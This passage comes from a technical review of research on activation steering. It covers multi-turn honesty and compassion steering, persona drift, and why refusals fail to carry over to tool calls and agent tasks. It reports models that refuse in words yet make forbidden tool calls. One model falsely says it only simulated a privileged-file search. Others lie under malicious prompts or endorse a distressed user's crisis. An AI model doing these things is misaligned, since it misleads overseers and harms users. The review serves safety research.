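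The traits followed the same pattern on Qwen. This doesn't contradict the loops seen with CAA on Qwen3-8B, because Herbster and colleagues used larger models and chose settings that kept single replies at least 90% as coherent as normal. Fixed-strength steering still deteriorated in the longer test.

### Steering the prompt or the reply

In these conversations, the researchers steered every token in the context, including the system prompt and the user's messages. In single replies, they also tried steering only the tokens the model generated. The table gives the scores for fixed-strength steering.

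| Trait and model | Malicious prompt, no steering | Reply steered | Everything steered | Good prompt, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, Llama | 24 | 38 | 75 | 93 |
| Honesty, Qwen | 31 | 45 | 80 | 94 |
| Compassion, Llama | 25 | 62 | 78 | 81 |
| Compassion, Qwen | 20 | 60 | 71 | 83 |

The best honesty score on Qwen across all three methods fell from 80 to 47 when steering was limited to the reply. Steering only the reply gives less than 30% of the gain from steering everything for honesty, but 70% to 78% for compassion.

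Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. That would explain the gap between compassion and honesty. Compassion is largely a matter of tone, which steering can add to each sentence as the model writes it. Honesty here means disclosing a fact that the prompt tells the model to hide, and much of the decision to hide it may be made before the model starts to write.

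This affects how to interpret the conversation results, because the malicious prompt stays in the context throughout, and so does the steering applied to it. The effect may therefore have lasted five turns mainly because steering weakened the malicious instruction, and less because it was applied to each new reply. If the bad behaviour came from training, steering would have no such instruction to weaken. The same honesty direction, applied with the target method, did help a version of Llama that fine-tuning had made misaligned, raising its score on the lying benchmark MASK from 46% to 79%. But MASK's prompts pressure the model to lie, so steering the prompt could account for part of that gain too.

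Honesty scores from steering the whole context can't be assumed to hold for methods that steer only generated tokens, as CAA does.

### Conversations that drift without steering

In a long conversation, steering also has to work despite changes in the model that would happen anyway. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured such changes in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded activations while each model played many of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and while it answered normally. The Assistant Axis is the average activation from the normal answers minus the average over the characters. A high position along it means the model is in its usual role as a helpful assistant.

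Another AI model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in their usual range when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. This pattern appeared in all three tested models and with three different models playing the user.

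This drift seems to depend on what the user says rather than on the number of turns. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model in its assistant role, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience drew it away. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen act as a broker of inside information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to its normal range and then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

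A model's position on the axis is also related to how often it gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues used a first turn to put a model in character and a second to make a harmful request. Position in the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), and models near the assistant end very rarely gave any.

To counter the drift, the researchers set a minimum position τ along the axis, a method they call activation capping:

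h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and a token is at 2, the minimum is −3, so the method adds 3v and brings the token up to 5. A token at 8 is unchanged. This resembles the target method of Herbster and colleagues, except that τ is both the boundary and the target, so tokens just below it move only slightly. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

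That figure comes from prompts with a single question. The evidence from long conversations is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, it answered more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, whereas the capped model recognised the signs of a crisis. Because the user messages were fixed, the replays don't show how users would have reacted to the new answers. The few conversations were also chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show how often capping works.

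This kind of drift helps explain why fixed-strength steering has trouble in conversations. The steering adds the same amount however far a message has pulled the model, so a strength sufficient for the hardest turn is excessive for the others. A method with a threshold adjusts the amount automatically. But every method here relies on the direction continuing to represent the same thing, and the truth direction that flipped during replayed conversations with Gemma 3 suggests that some directions don't.

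### Whether the tests are long enough

These experiments support claims about answers of a few thousand tokens and conversations of up to ten turns. Llama's compassionate replies were typically about 360 tokens long, so ten of them would total roughly 3,600. The VERS test allowed 6,144 tokens, but most steered answers were probably much shorter. The 15-turn conversations on the Assistant Axis measured drift in unsteered models, so they don't show how well a remedy lasts.

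The samples are also too small to rule out rare breakdowns. If none of 20 conversations collapsed, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 conversations, the limit is about 7%. Either rate would be unacceptable for a service with millions of users.

Adding variety to the test conversations would help more than adding similar turns. In the honesty test, the user keeps asking about one failure, and in the compassion test, one distressed person keeps seeking support. Neither tests what happens when a user changes the subject and returns to it 30 turns later, or asks the assistant to drop the steered behaviour. Since the latest message strongly influences a model's position, ten varied turns might be a harder test than 50 similar ones. Steering the impostors in Among Us, a deception game, towards honesty involved longer and less predictable exchanges,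 but the share of games won doesn't show how the effect changed from turn to turn.

The conversation tests also kept the steering on throughout, so they don't show whether the first steered reply alone would have influenced the tenth, as the idea of a self-continuing pattern predicts. Turning the steering off after the first turn in half of the conversations would test this directly.

Text quality is the clearest reason for caution about extrapolating to longer conversations. In the five-turn honesty test, repetition within replies stayed below 5% for every method, so fixed-strength steering looked safe. In the ten-turn compassion test, repetition under fixed-strength steering started at about 4% and had more than quadrupled by turn nine. The two tests used different traits and steering strengths, so length may not be the only cause, but a method that passes at ten turns could similarly fail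 at 50.

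## Whether control over words extends to tool calls

The effects described so far all appeared in text, but an agent also calls tools. A vector that makes an agent write a refusal achieves little if the agent still makes the harmful tool call. Refusal is the easiest behaviour to test in this setting, because researchers can give a model the same harmful request with and without tools and check the calls with a program.

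### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

The closest comparison comes from *Behavior Beyond Text*, published in October 2026. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has three versions: a chat question, a request to a model with tools, and a request with tools plus added pressure, such as a user who claims to be general counsel with full access rights. The 20 tools are mock functions for tasks such as retrieving a patient record or changing a grade, and each has one forbidden use, which a short program detects. For example, a model may retrieve a patient's record but not ask for the protected health information in it. On harmless requests, these programs flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs.

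The main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests in all three versions and refused about 289 of them in chat. When it had tools, it made a forbidden call on about 150 of those 289, a divergence of 52%. Under added pressure, it did so on about 190.

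| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence | Divergence under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's divergence was more than twice Llama's. Pressure had less effect than the tools did.

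Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool on just 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. So the share of requests that end in an unsafe call has two parts:

unsafe calls per request = calls per request × unsafe rate among calls made

Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made on harmful requests were unsafe. A high rate is partly expected, because these requests ask for something forbidden and the right response is often to make no call. The rate is more useful for working out what an intervention changed. If the number of unsafe calls falls but the rate doesn't, the model is making fewer calls and those it makes are no safer.

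Sometimes a model refuses and makes the tool call in the same reply. In one transcript, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a search for a privileged legal file and would not execute it. According to the log, it did make the call, with the option for privileged material switched on.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) counted how often six leading models of early 2026 refused a request in writing but also attempted a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 interactions even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those interactions (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

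These cases don't all show a model acting against a decision it had already made. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, which comes after the last tool call, so a model may have fetched the records and declined to share them only after seeing what they were. Refusing at that point still protects the data if the tool only reads records, but it doesn't reverse a payment the tool has already made.

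Here too, the results depend on whether the model made any calls. With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of interactions, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among interactions with at least one call, the rate was only 11% to 24% across all six models. Claude's lead came mostly from making no calls in 74% of interactions. In most of the test's domains, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that called anything had few ways to be safe. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared to become safer when the prompt encouraged tool use, going from 21% to 50%, because for some reason it then made fewer calls.

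Counting tool calls alone can also make a model look safer than it is. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a harmful request, a relevant web address and a tool that fetches the page. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8% of requests, far less than any other model. But it often answered harmfully from memory, and 67% of its responses were harmful overall, the third-highest rate of the seven. An intervention that stops calls could also leave a model giving harmful answers from memory, so its evaluation needs to include what the model writes when it doesn't call the tool.

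### Which part of the tool setting weakens refusal

*Behavior Beyond Text* cannot show why refusals fail to carry over to tool calls, because its chat and tool prompts differ in wording as well as in access to tools. The chat prompts never mention a tool, while the tool prompts often tell the model to use a particular one. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to tool access itself.

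Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open models. To separate the effects of instructions and tools, they changed only these and kept the wording of each harmful request fixed. In one condition, the system prompt described the model as a tool-using agent but offered no tools. In another, the model had tools but was told to answer in prose. In the last, it had tools and an instruction to act.

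Describing the model as an agent made little difference to how often it refused requests. Showing it the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, and telling it to act lowered refusal further. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in chat, 96% as an agent without tools, 40% with the tools visible and 10% when told to act. Across the eight models, refusal fell by 16 to 84 percentage points from chat to action, and showing the tools accounted for 35% to 88% of that drop. Part of that share came from agent instructions that still asked for tool calls. Without those instructions, showing the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the drop.

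So wording explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it in every model. The scoring method also changed when tools were added. An LLM judge scored the conditions without tools, and a program that looked for the relevant calls scored those with tools. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that such differences may contribute to the gap.

A narrower explanation is the format in which the prompt describes the tools. Developers usually write these descriptions as a schema, a nested block of code that lists each function and its arguments. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a refusal direction taken from chat separated harmful from benign requests in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.927 in chat and 0.740 with a full agent prompt. Rewriting the schema as plain text with the same information raised it to 0.885, while keeping the schema but replacing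 the meaningful words with invented ones raised it only to 0.776. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored 0.916, so length wasn't the main cause. Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern with smaller drops.

Pan and colleagues turned this into a safeguard. The model first judges the request with the tools described in plain text, and the request goes to the normal agent, with the original schema, only if the model considers it safe. Across four models, the average refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 24% to 71%. The same two-stage check with the schema left in place reached 45%, which supports their explanation. However, most of that difference comes from Llama and Qwen, and GPT-5.4 mini refused more often when the check kept the schema.

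The safeguard raised overall accuracy from 61% to 80% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. But if handling a harmful request correctly means refusing it, these averages imply that accuracy on benign requests fell from about 98% to 89%. This trade-off is still better than those in most of the steering results below.

### Restoring the refusal signal

If the optimists are right that the refusal direction is present but weaker when a model has tools, strengthening it should restore the refusals. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested this in several ways.

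Each model's refusal direction r is its average activation on harmful chat requests minus its average on benign ones, taken at the last token before the reply and scaled to length 1. A prompt's refusal signal, s = h·r, measures how far its activation h lies along r. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Since most calls on harmful requests were unsafe, the signal may largely be predicting whether the model will make any call at all.

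To test whether the weaker signal causes the calls, the researchers reset it to its value in the matching chat prompt:

h′ = h + (s_chat − s_tool) r

If the signal is 10 in chat and 4 with tools, resetting it to its chat level adds 6r and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Without the reset, about 150 of 300 harmful prompts (50%) led Qwen to make unsafe tool calls. The reset prevented about 36 of these calls (24%). Qwen made a safer call in roughly 14 of those cases and no call in the other 22.

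| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | By a safer call | By no call | Unsafe rate among remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

The intervention stopped nearly all of Gemma's unsafe calls, but it did so by blocking the tool call itself, and Gemma made few unsafe calls to begin with. A shared direction for chat and tool use didn't guarantee success. The method prevented a smaller share of unsafe calls in Qwen and Mistral, which had a shared direction, than in Command R, where the two directions differed.

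The researchers also steered with the refusal direction at increasing strengths. The table leaves out strengths at which a quarter or more of the outputs were degenerate.

| Model | Strength | Harmful requests with an unsafe call | Unsafe rate among calls made | Benign requests with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 54% | 88% | 66% |
| | 200 | 39% | 80% | 63% |
| | 450 | 24% | 76% | 48% |
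| Mistral 7B | 0 | 27% | 70% | 51% |
| | 5 | 17% | 56% | 52% |
| | 11 | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 52% | 67% | 93% |
| | 9 | 36% | 73% | 71% |
| | 20 | 2% | 80% | 12% |

Mistral gave the best result, at a steering strength of 5. Its unsafe calls fell by more than a third, its benign calls held steady, and the remaining calls were somewhat safer. Mild steering also cut Command R's unsafe calls from 12% to 4% with little loss of benign calls, although the model refused more benign requests in words. But no setting removed nearly all unsafe calls without removing most benign ones or ruining the text. In Llama, the strongest usable setting stopped almost all calls, and most of the few that remained were unsafe.

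Some of this may reflect a poor choice of direction. Weakening the direction made chat refusals less common in three models, as expected, but more common in Qwen and Gemma. At the selected layer, only Command R's direction passed a standard check for leaving harmless replies largely unchanged. The selected layers were also 81% to 84% of the way through the models. In the audit of multiple-choice steering by Gao and colleagues, vectors added at about that depth mostly pushed particular output tokens, and the same could be true here.

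Nawal and colleagues ran a separate test with different models and a different task. They estimated a refusal direction from replies written without tools, then steered along it as the model decided whether to fetch the page. After they subtracted the effect of a random direction, steering changed the call rate in four of seven models, but the size and even the sign of the change varied. Training models to refuse in plain text worked somewhat better. It reduced harmful calls in the three cases where the trained model could still use the tool normally, but didn't eliminate them.

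Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B away from the schema instead of towards refusal. They took the average change in activations caused by switching from plain text to a schema, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it generated its reply. At a strength of 4, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. At a strength of 8, harmful calls fell to 2.5%, but 77.5% of the outputs were invalid. Judged only by harmful calls, 8 would have looked like the better setting. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate calls the milder setting would have stopped.

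### Recognising harm without acting on it

Most of the evidence suggests that models with tools still detect when a request is harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues took a direction that separates harmful from benign requests in chat and applied it to prompts with tools, where it still had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. In chat, models refused even requests that registered as only mildly harmful, but the threshold for refusal was much higher with tools. Refusals with tools were also easier to overcome with adversarial attacks.

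They also found that adding tools shifted the activations about as much along random directions as along the harm direction. The weaker refusal signal in *Behavior Beyond Text* may therefore be partly a side effect of a general shift. That would help explain why resetting the signal had so little effect.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether three models of 24 to 32 billion parameters act on their judgements. Each scenario describes a task, some facts and a tool call that is possible but against policy. In one version the model judges whether to allow or block the call, and in the other it chooses its next action from several calls. Some models correctly judged that a call should be blocked and still preferred to make it.

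The researchers found directions that pushed the models' judgement towards "block", and others that pushed their choice of action away from the forbidden call. At the same strength, the judgement directions had only 1.0% to 3.6% of the action directions' effect on the choice. The action directions had an advantage because the researchers derived them from the same score they used to measure success. Even so, their effect was small. In Qwen3-32B, the best-documented example, they lowered the forbidden call's relative score by about 9%. The researchers also only scored a fixed list of calls, so the models never acted freely.

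In a further experiment, the model wrote its verdict and later chose an action in the same text. In Qwen, steering just before the verdict made "block" about 65 times more likely relative to "allow". When the written verdict was held fixed, steering changed the later choice no more than a random push did. In Mistral Small, replacing the internal state strongly affected the action only when it also changed the written verdict. This fits the finding in *VERS* that steered activations had little lasting effect on most later tokens when the words stayed the same. So a vector that changes an agent's stated judgement may still affect its actions, but mainly by changing words that the agent later reads.

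### Vectors taken from the decision to call

The results look much better when the vector comes from tool calling itself. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that one verb can determine whether a model calls a tool. Qwen3-8B calls its file-writing tool when asked to "write" a function into a file, but replies in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers collected 300 pairs of coding prompts that differed only in the verb, and kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision. They then built a tool-call vector v the same way as a CAA vector, by taking the average difference between activations on the "write" and "discuss" prompts at layer 24 and the last prompt token.

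They added or subtracted v once, at that one token, and checked whether the first token of the reply was the special marker that opens a tool call. On 200 new coding pairs, adding v turned every text reply into a call, and subtracting it turned every call into text. After adjusting the vector's length for each task, they got the same result for web search, database queries and email.

The harder test used τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which agents use tools. The prompts were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long, offered 16 to 43 tools and included earlier calls and their results. The vector from the coding prompts, at its original strength, removed 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made and induced a call on 70.0% of the turns where it would have replied in text. A random vector of the same length removed 1.5% and induced none. This is good evidence that interventions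 can hold up in agentic settings, because a direction found in short coding prompts also worked in long customer-service conversations.

The effect varied a lot across the seven models tested. Subtracting a model's own vector removed 37% to 97% of calls, and adding it induced calls on 7.5% to 92% of text turns. For two of the models, the vectors came from τ²-Bench telecoms conversations instead of coding prompts, so their results are weaker evidence about transfer from coding. One of the two, Qwen3.5-4B, had the lowest rate of induced calls even though the researchers tested it in the same domain.

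It is also much easier to stop a call than to start one. Random vectors never induced a call in τ²-Bench, but they stopped up to 17% of calls in one model. On requests that implied a need for a tool without asking for one, stronger random vectors stopped 74% of that model's calls. A call must begin with one particular token, so any disturbance that displaces this token counts as stopping the call. Induced calls are therefore stronger evidence than stopped calls that a direction has a specific meaning. When steering towards refusal reduces calls, researchers need a random-vector control to show that refusal contributed to the reduction.

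Gong and colleagues also offer an explanation for why models with tools call them so readily. When the prompt contained only the instructions on how to format a tool call, Qwen3-8B's probability of calling was close to 100% for both neutral and discussion verbs. Without those instructions, it was close to zero. The instructions make calling the default, which verbs such as "discuss" mainly suppress and "write" mostly leaves in place. Pan and colleagues similarly suggest that schemas cue models to execute because training repeatedly pairs schemas with action. The two studies differ on the schema's effect. In Gong and colleagues' prompts, adding it made the model more responsive to the verb, whereas Pan and colleagues found that it made harmful requests harder to tell from benign ones. Both findings could hold, because responding to "discuss" and responding to harm are different abilities.

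### Switching from one tool to another

A model that decides to call a tool must also choose which one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built a vector for each tool by averaging the model's activations at the end of two or three requests that needed it. Adding tool B's vector minus tool A's should then switch the model from A to B. In eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the exact name of the target tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, while random vectors did so in at most three pairs.

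In the main test, steering never switched a request from one tool to another when both names began with the same word, such as get_weather and get_news. Wu and colleagues added the steering vector at the last layer and at the last token of the prompt, where it can change only the first token of the reply. That token was "get" for both tools, and the model then completed the name it would have written without steering. With 150 tools, nearly every steered call began with the right word, but only 20% to 25% had the right full name.

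Steering can change which tool a model calls by directly raising the score of the tool's name, much as it can push a model towards an answer letter in multiple-choice tests. In both cases, how much of the effect this explains depends on the layer. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the vector that directly raises tool-name scores, almost all the switches between tools disappeared at the last layer. But 92% to 100% remained at the middle layers where steering had the clearest advantage over simply raising those scores. The middle-layer vectors therefore capture something about the choice of tool beyond its name.

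Results were weaker in realistic settings. At individual points in stored conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, steering switched the tool in 31% to 43% of calls across the three models tested. Attempts to control an argument's value failed. Some models adapted their arguments to the new tool, but they did much the same when the researchers just supplied the tool's name, so the steering vector probably didn't carry information about the arguments.

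Most target tools didn't suit the user's request, so a successful switch was usually a mistake. Wu and colleagues say their scores measure control over the tool's name and that they did not check whether the steered calls were correct. When they used the vectors to pick tools in live airline tasks, task success did not change significantly.

### Calling less and calling more

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to stop models from using tools unnecessarily and checked whether the answers were still right. They had five models begin each step with a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", and built vectors from the difference between activations at reasoning headings and at tool headings. They steered only as the model began a new heading. One intervention discouraged tool headings, and another removed the discouraging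 component so that the model called tools more often. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems and on questions that need up-to-date information.

| | Steered to call less | Unsteered | Steered to call more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: calls per question | 0.35 | 1.93 | 2.25 |
| Maths: accuracy | 48.3% | 51.0% | 48.8% |
| Current information: calls per question | 1.50 | 2.05 | 3.87 |
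| Current information: accuracy | 45% | 56% | 44% |

In maths, steering removed most of the model's tool calls with little loss of accuracy, so many of those calls were probably unnecessary. Mistral Small lost more accuracy, falling from 76% to 65%. On questions about current information, accuracy fell in every model whether steering reduced the calls or increased them. In a third test, models had to ask users for missing details, and when they asked fewer questions, they generally recovered less of the information they needed.

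A drop in tool calls can't explain all of the loss of accuracy. On the current-information questions, the intervention meant to reduce calls left Mistral Nemo's average unchanged at about 1.2 per question, but accuracy still fell from 59% to 47%. Steering must have made the model's calls less useful or made it worse at using the results.

The vector's effect also depended on the format. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector built from Markdown headings removed 64% of calls when the model had to write its actions in JSON, but a vector built from JSON removed only 15.5% of calls with Markdown headings. Agents use many formats, but most steering tests keep the format fixed and would miss this difference.

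Being able to read a model's decision didn't guarantee control over it either. In Llama 3.1 70B, a probe separated code headings from reasoning headings perfectly. But steering along the probe's direction still left 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, while steering along the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of heading left only 0.24.

### Acting and acting well

The researchers used different measures to judge the apparent success of vectors taken from tool calls and the failure of refusal vectors. Gong and colleagues measured whether steering started or stopped a call. By that measure, refusal steering also works. At a strength of 20, it cut the share of harmful requests on which Llama 3.1 70B called any tool from 77% to 3%. *Behavior Beyond Text* counts this as a failure because the steering also stopped most benign calls. The tool-call vector has not been tested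 on whether it can stop harmful calls while allowing benign ones. It would probably do no better, since its training pairs contrast acting with talking and don't distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

Both kinds of vector thus mainly control whether the model acts. That is useful for an agent that calls tools too often, or for stopping an agent in an emergency. It doesn't help when an agent should retrieve a patient's record without the protected part, because the model should still make the call but change one argument. A vector that changes the argument would need training pairs in which the model calls the same tool safely and unsafely. None of these studies built one, and the failure to control argument values suggests that doing so may be difficult.

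Until then, the refusal direction may be more promising as a way to decide when to intervene. *Behavior Beyond Text* recommends steering only when an unsafe call is likely, much as the selective methods for conversation correct only the tokens that need it. The signal would have to become more accurate first, because even in the model where it worked best, it ranked a safe run as riskier than an unsafe one about one time in seven.

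## Steering across complete agent tasks

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) notes that steering can switch a model between tools with high accuracy on single-turn menus, where the test ends once the model chooses. In a complete task, the agent also has to read the result, decide what to do next and keep going until it succeeds or gives up. Researchers have tested steering on whole tool-use conversations, coding problems and a deception game, and the size of the effect varies greatly between them.

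### Vectors from single replies, tested on 600 conversations

RealControlBench, which Cai and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest of these tests. It compares prompting with six steering methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Four of the methods are CAA, ITI, steering along a probe's weights and, on Gemma only, steering with a sparse autoencoder feature. The other two are PCA, which uses the direction along which activations vary most, and LAT, which uses the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most.

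The tool-use vectors come from 8,100 pairs of replies to single requests. Both replies in a pair answer the same user with the same tools available, but only one makes the target choice, which is to call a tool, ask or abstain. Cai and colleagues used these pairs for two tests. In the single-turn test, the model makes a first decision, and a script then supplies whatever was missing so that the model can call the tool.

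The multi-turn test has 600 conversations in which a program executes every call and tracks its effects. In 200 of them, the agent has everything it needs. In another 200, the user leaves out a detail, and in the rest, a necessary tool is missing at first. The agent succeeds only if its calls have the right outcome. When something is missing, it must also ask or decline at the right moment instead of calling too early. The table shows some of the methods.

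| Model | Method | First decision | Follow-up | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 32.00% | 13.00% | 8.33% |
| | Prompting | 40.50% | 24.50% | 9.50% |
| | PCA | 42.00% | 16.25% | 9.50% |
| | LAT | 40.33% | 18.00% | 10.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 25.67% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| | Prompting | 41.00% | 20.75% | 4.67% |
| | PCA | 29.17% | 4.00% | 5.67% |
| | Linear probe | 25.83% | 1.75% | 7.00% |
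| Gemma 2 9B | None | 38.67% | 20.50% | 0.50% |
| | Prompting | 65.67% | 45.25% | 1.00% |
| | LAT | 44.83% | 26.50% | 1.17% |

At the first decision, a steering method beat prompting only on Qwen, and that lead disappeared at the follow-up. Prompting beat the best steering method at the first decision by 12 points on Llama and 19 on Gemma.

Over whole conversations, the best steering method completed more tasks than prompting on all three models, but completion rates were low. On Qwen, LAT completed 63 of the 600 conversations, compared with 50 without steering, a difference that may be due to chance. On Gemma, the count rose from 3 to 7. Llama improved more, from 18 to 42, but the agent still failed 93% of the time.

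On Llama, the linear probe's direction did best over whole conversations, even though it left the first decision almost unchanged and slightly lowered the follow-up score. A developer who chose a method by its single-turn score would have picked PCA instead. The gain must come from something that the first decision doesn't capture, perhaps fewer premature calls, but the overall scores don't show which requirement the agent met more often.

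RealControlBench also tests whether a vector can replace an instruction that has been removed from the prompt, such as one to answer in lowercase. Across five such constraints, the best steering method averaged 28% to 39%, depending on the model, while prompting averaged 90% to 96%. No steering method got any model to end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" The weakness seen with rhymes matters more in agent tasks, because agents often need to produce an exact string in a particular place, such as a file name or a closing bracket.

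Shortening an agent's reasoning would save time and money, but in these experiments steering either barely shortened it or made the answers much less accurate. On Llama, steering along the probe direction cut the reasoning by 23%, and accuracy on maths problems fell from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt asking for brevity cut it by 30%, with accuracy at 47.2%. On Qwen, no steering method cut the reasoning by more than about 3%, whereas the prompt cut it by 41.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

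Steering meant to improve reasoning also had uneven results. All five methods tested on Qwen raised its accuracy on new problems from the dataset used to derive the vectors, but none raised it on the AMC 2023 competition. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, Qwen solved 3 without steering and between 3 and 8 with it, depending on the method.

### Keeping coding agents on course

Steering vectors taken from an agent's own trajectories may work better than those taken from single replies. *TACT* (Sui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering method for "agent drift", the tendency of coding agents to get worse over long trajectories. It focuses on overthinking, in which the agent keeps reasoning over information it already has, and overacting, in which it keeps calling tools without taking in the latest results or finding new evidence. The researchers labelled trajectory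 steps by type and looked for the corresponding directions in the residual stream.

Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, describe two versions of the intervention. Let z be an activation's position along one of the two directions, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. The versions are

cap: z′ = clip(z, −k, k)

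gate: z′ = z + λ [ clip(z, −k, k) − z ]

The clip function leaves z unchanged if it lies between −k and k, and otherwise moves it to the nearer edge. If k is 2 and z is 3, the cap moves z to 2. The gate moves it to 2.5 when λ is 0.5, and past the edge to 1.5 when λ is 1.5. An agent that is neither overthinking nor overacting should mostly stay inside the range, where neither the cap nor the gate changes z.

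*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies similar limits to a model's reasoning. A cap limits unwanted reasoning, and a floor raises a direction that would otherwise be missing, in this case the one for references to the document that sets out how the model should behave.

Luan and colleagues rebuilt *TACT* from its published description, because its code wasn't yet public, and tested it on Qwen3.5-27B. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues in software projects for an agent to resolve, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks for it to complete on a command line. Luan and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that can change k or λ at every turn.

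| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Gate | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Cap | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Adaptive gate | 63.0% | 32.6% |
| Adaptive cap | 65.0% | 34.8% |

Unlike most steering results, these are based on completed tasks. The agent resolved more issues with the intervention, even though it could have disrupted any turn in runs that could last 200 turns or more. At the least, any damage didn't outweigh the benefit.

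The gains are uncertain because the samples are small. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the agent solved 29 with the cap instead of 25, and 31 with the adaptive version. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but every reported score is a whole percentage, which would be unlikely if all 500 were used. The scores probably come from 100 tasks, in which case the agent resolved seven more with the cap than without steering. The comparison also lacks a cap along random directions, which would show whether the gain comes from limiting overthinking and overacting or from limiting extreme activations in general.

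The agent's success or failure is known only at the end of a task, after the adaptive version may have used several steering strengths, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. At each turn, the method therefore relies on a hint, an estimate of how well each candidate strength would keep the activations inside the normal range. At the end, it subtracts the total reward that the hints predicted from the task's actual reward. It updates its estimates only if it used the same strength throughout, and divides the difference by the probability of doing so.

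Suppose the hints for one strength predicted a total of 40, the actual total was 30, and the method had a 50% chance of using that strength throughout the task. When it does, it records an error of (30 − 40) / 0.5 = −20, and when it doesn't, it records 0. The average is −10, which is the true error.

Luan and colleagues prove that this procedure does nearly as well over time as the best single strength, and that the gap shrinks as the hints improve. The proof assumes that the reward for each turn is fixed in advance and independent of earlier choices. This assumption fails for a coding agent, because a bad edit at turn 10 changes what any strength can achieve at turn 11.

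Their argument for adapting the steering strength λ at all comes from four SWE-bench tasks, each run at five values of λ. The agent solved at most two tasks at any single value, but it would have solved three if the best value for each task had been chosen afterwards. This is weak evidence, because even if λ made no difference and the agent got lucky on some runs, picking the best of five runs for each task would also beat any single value.

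### Five vectors and one tendency to act

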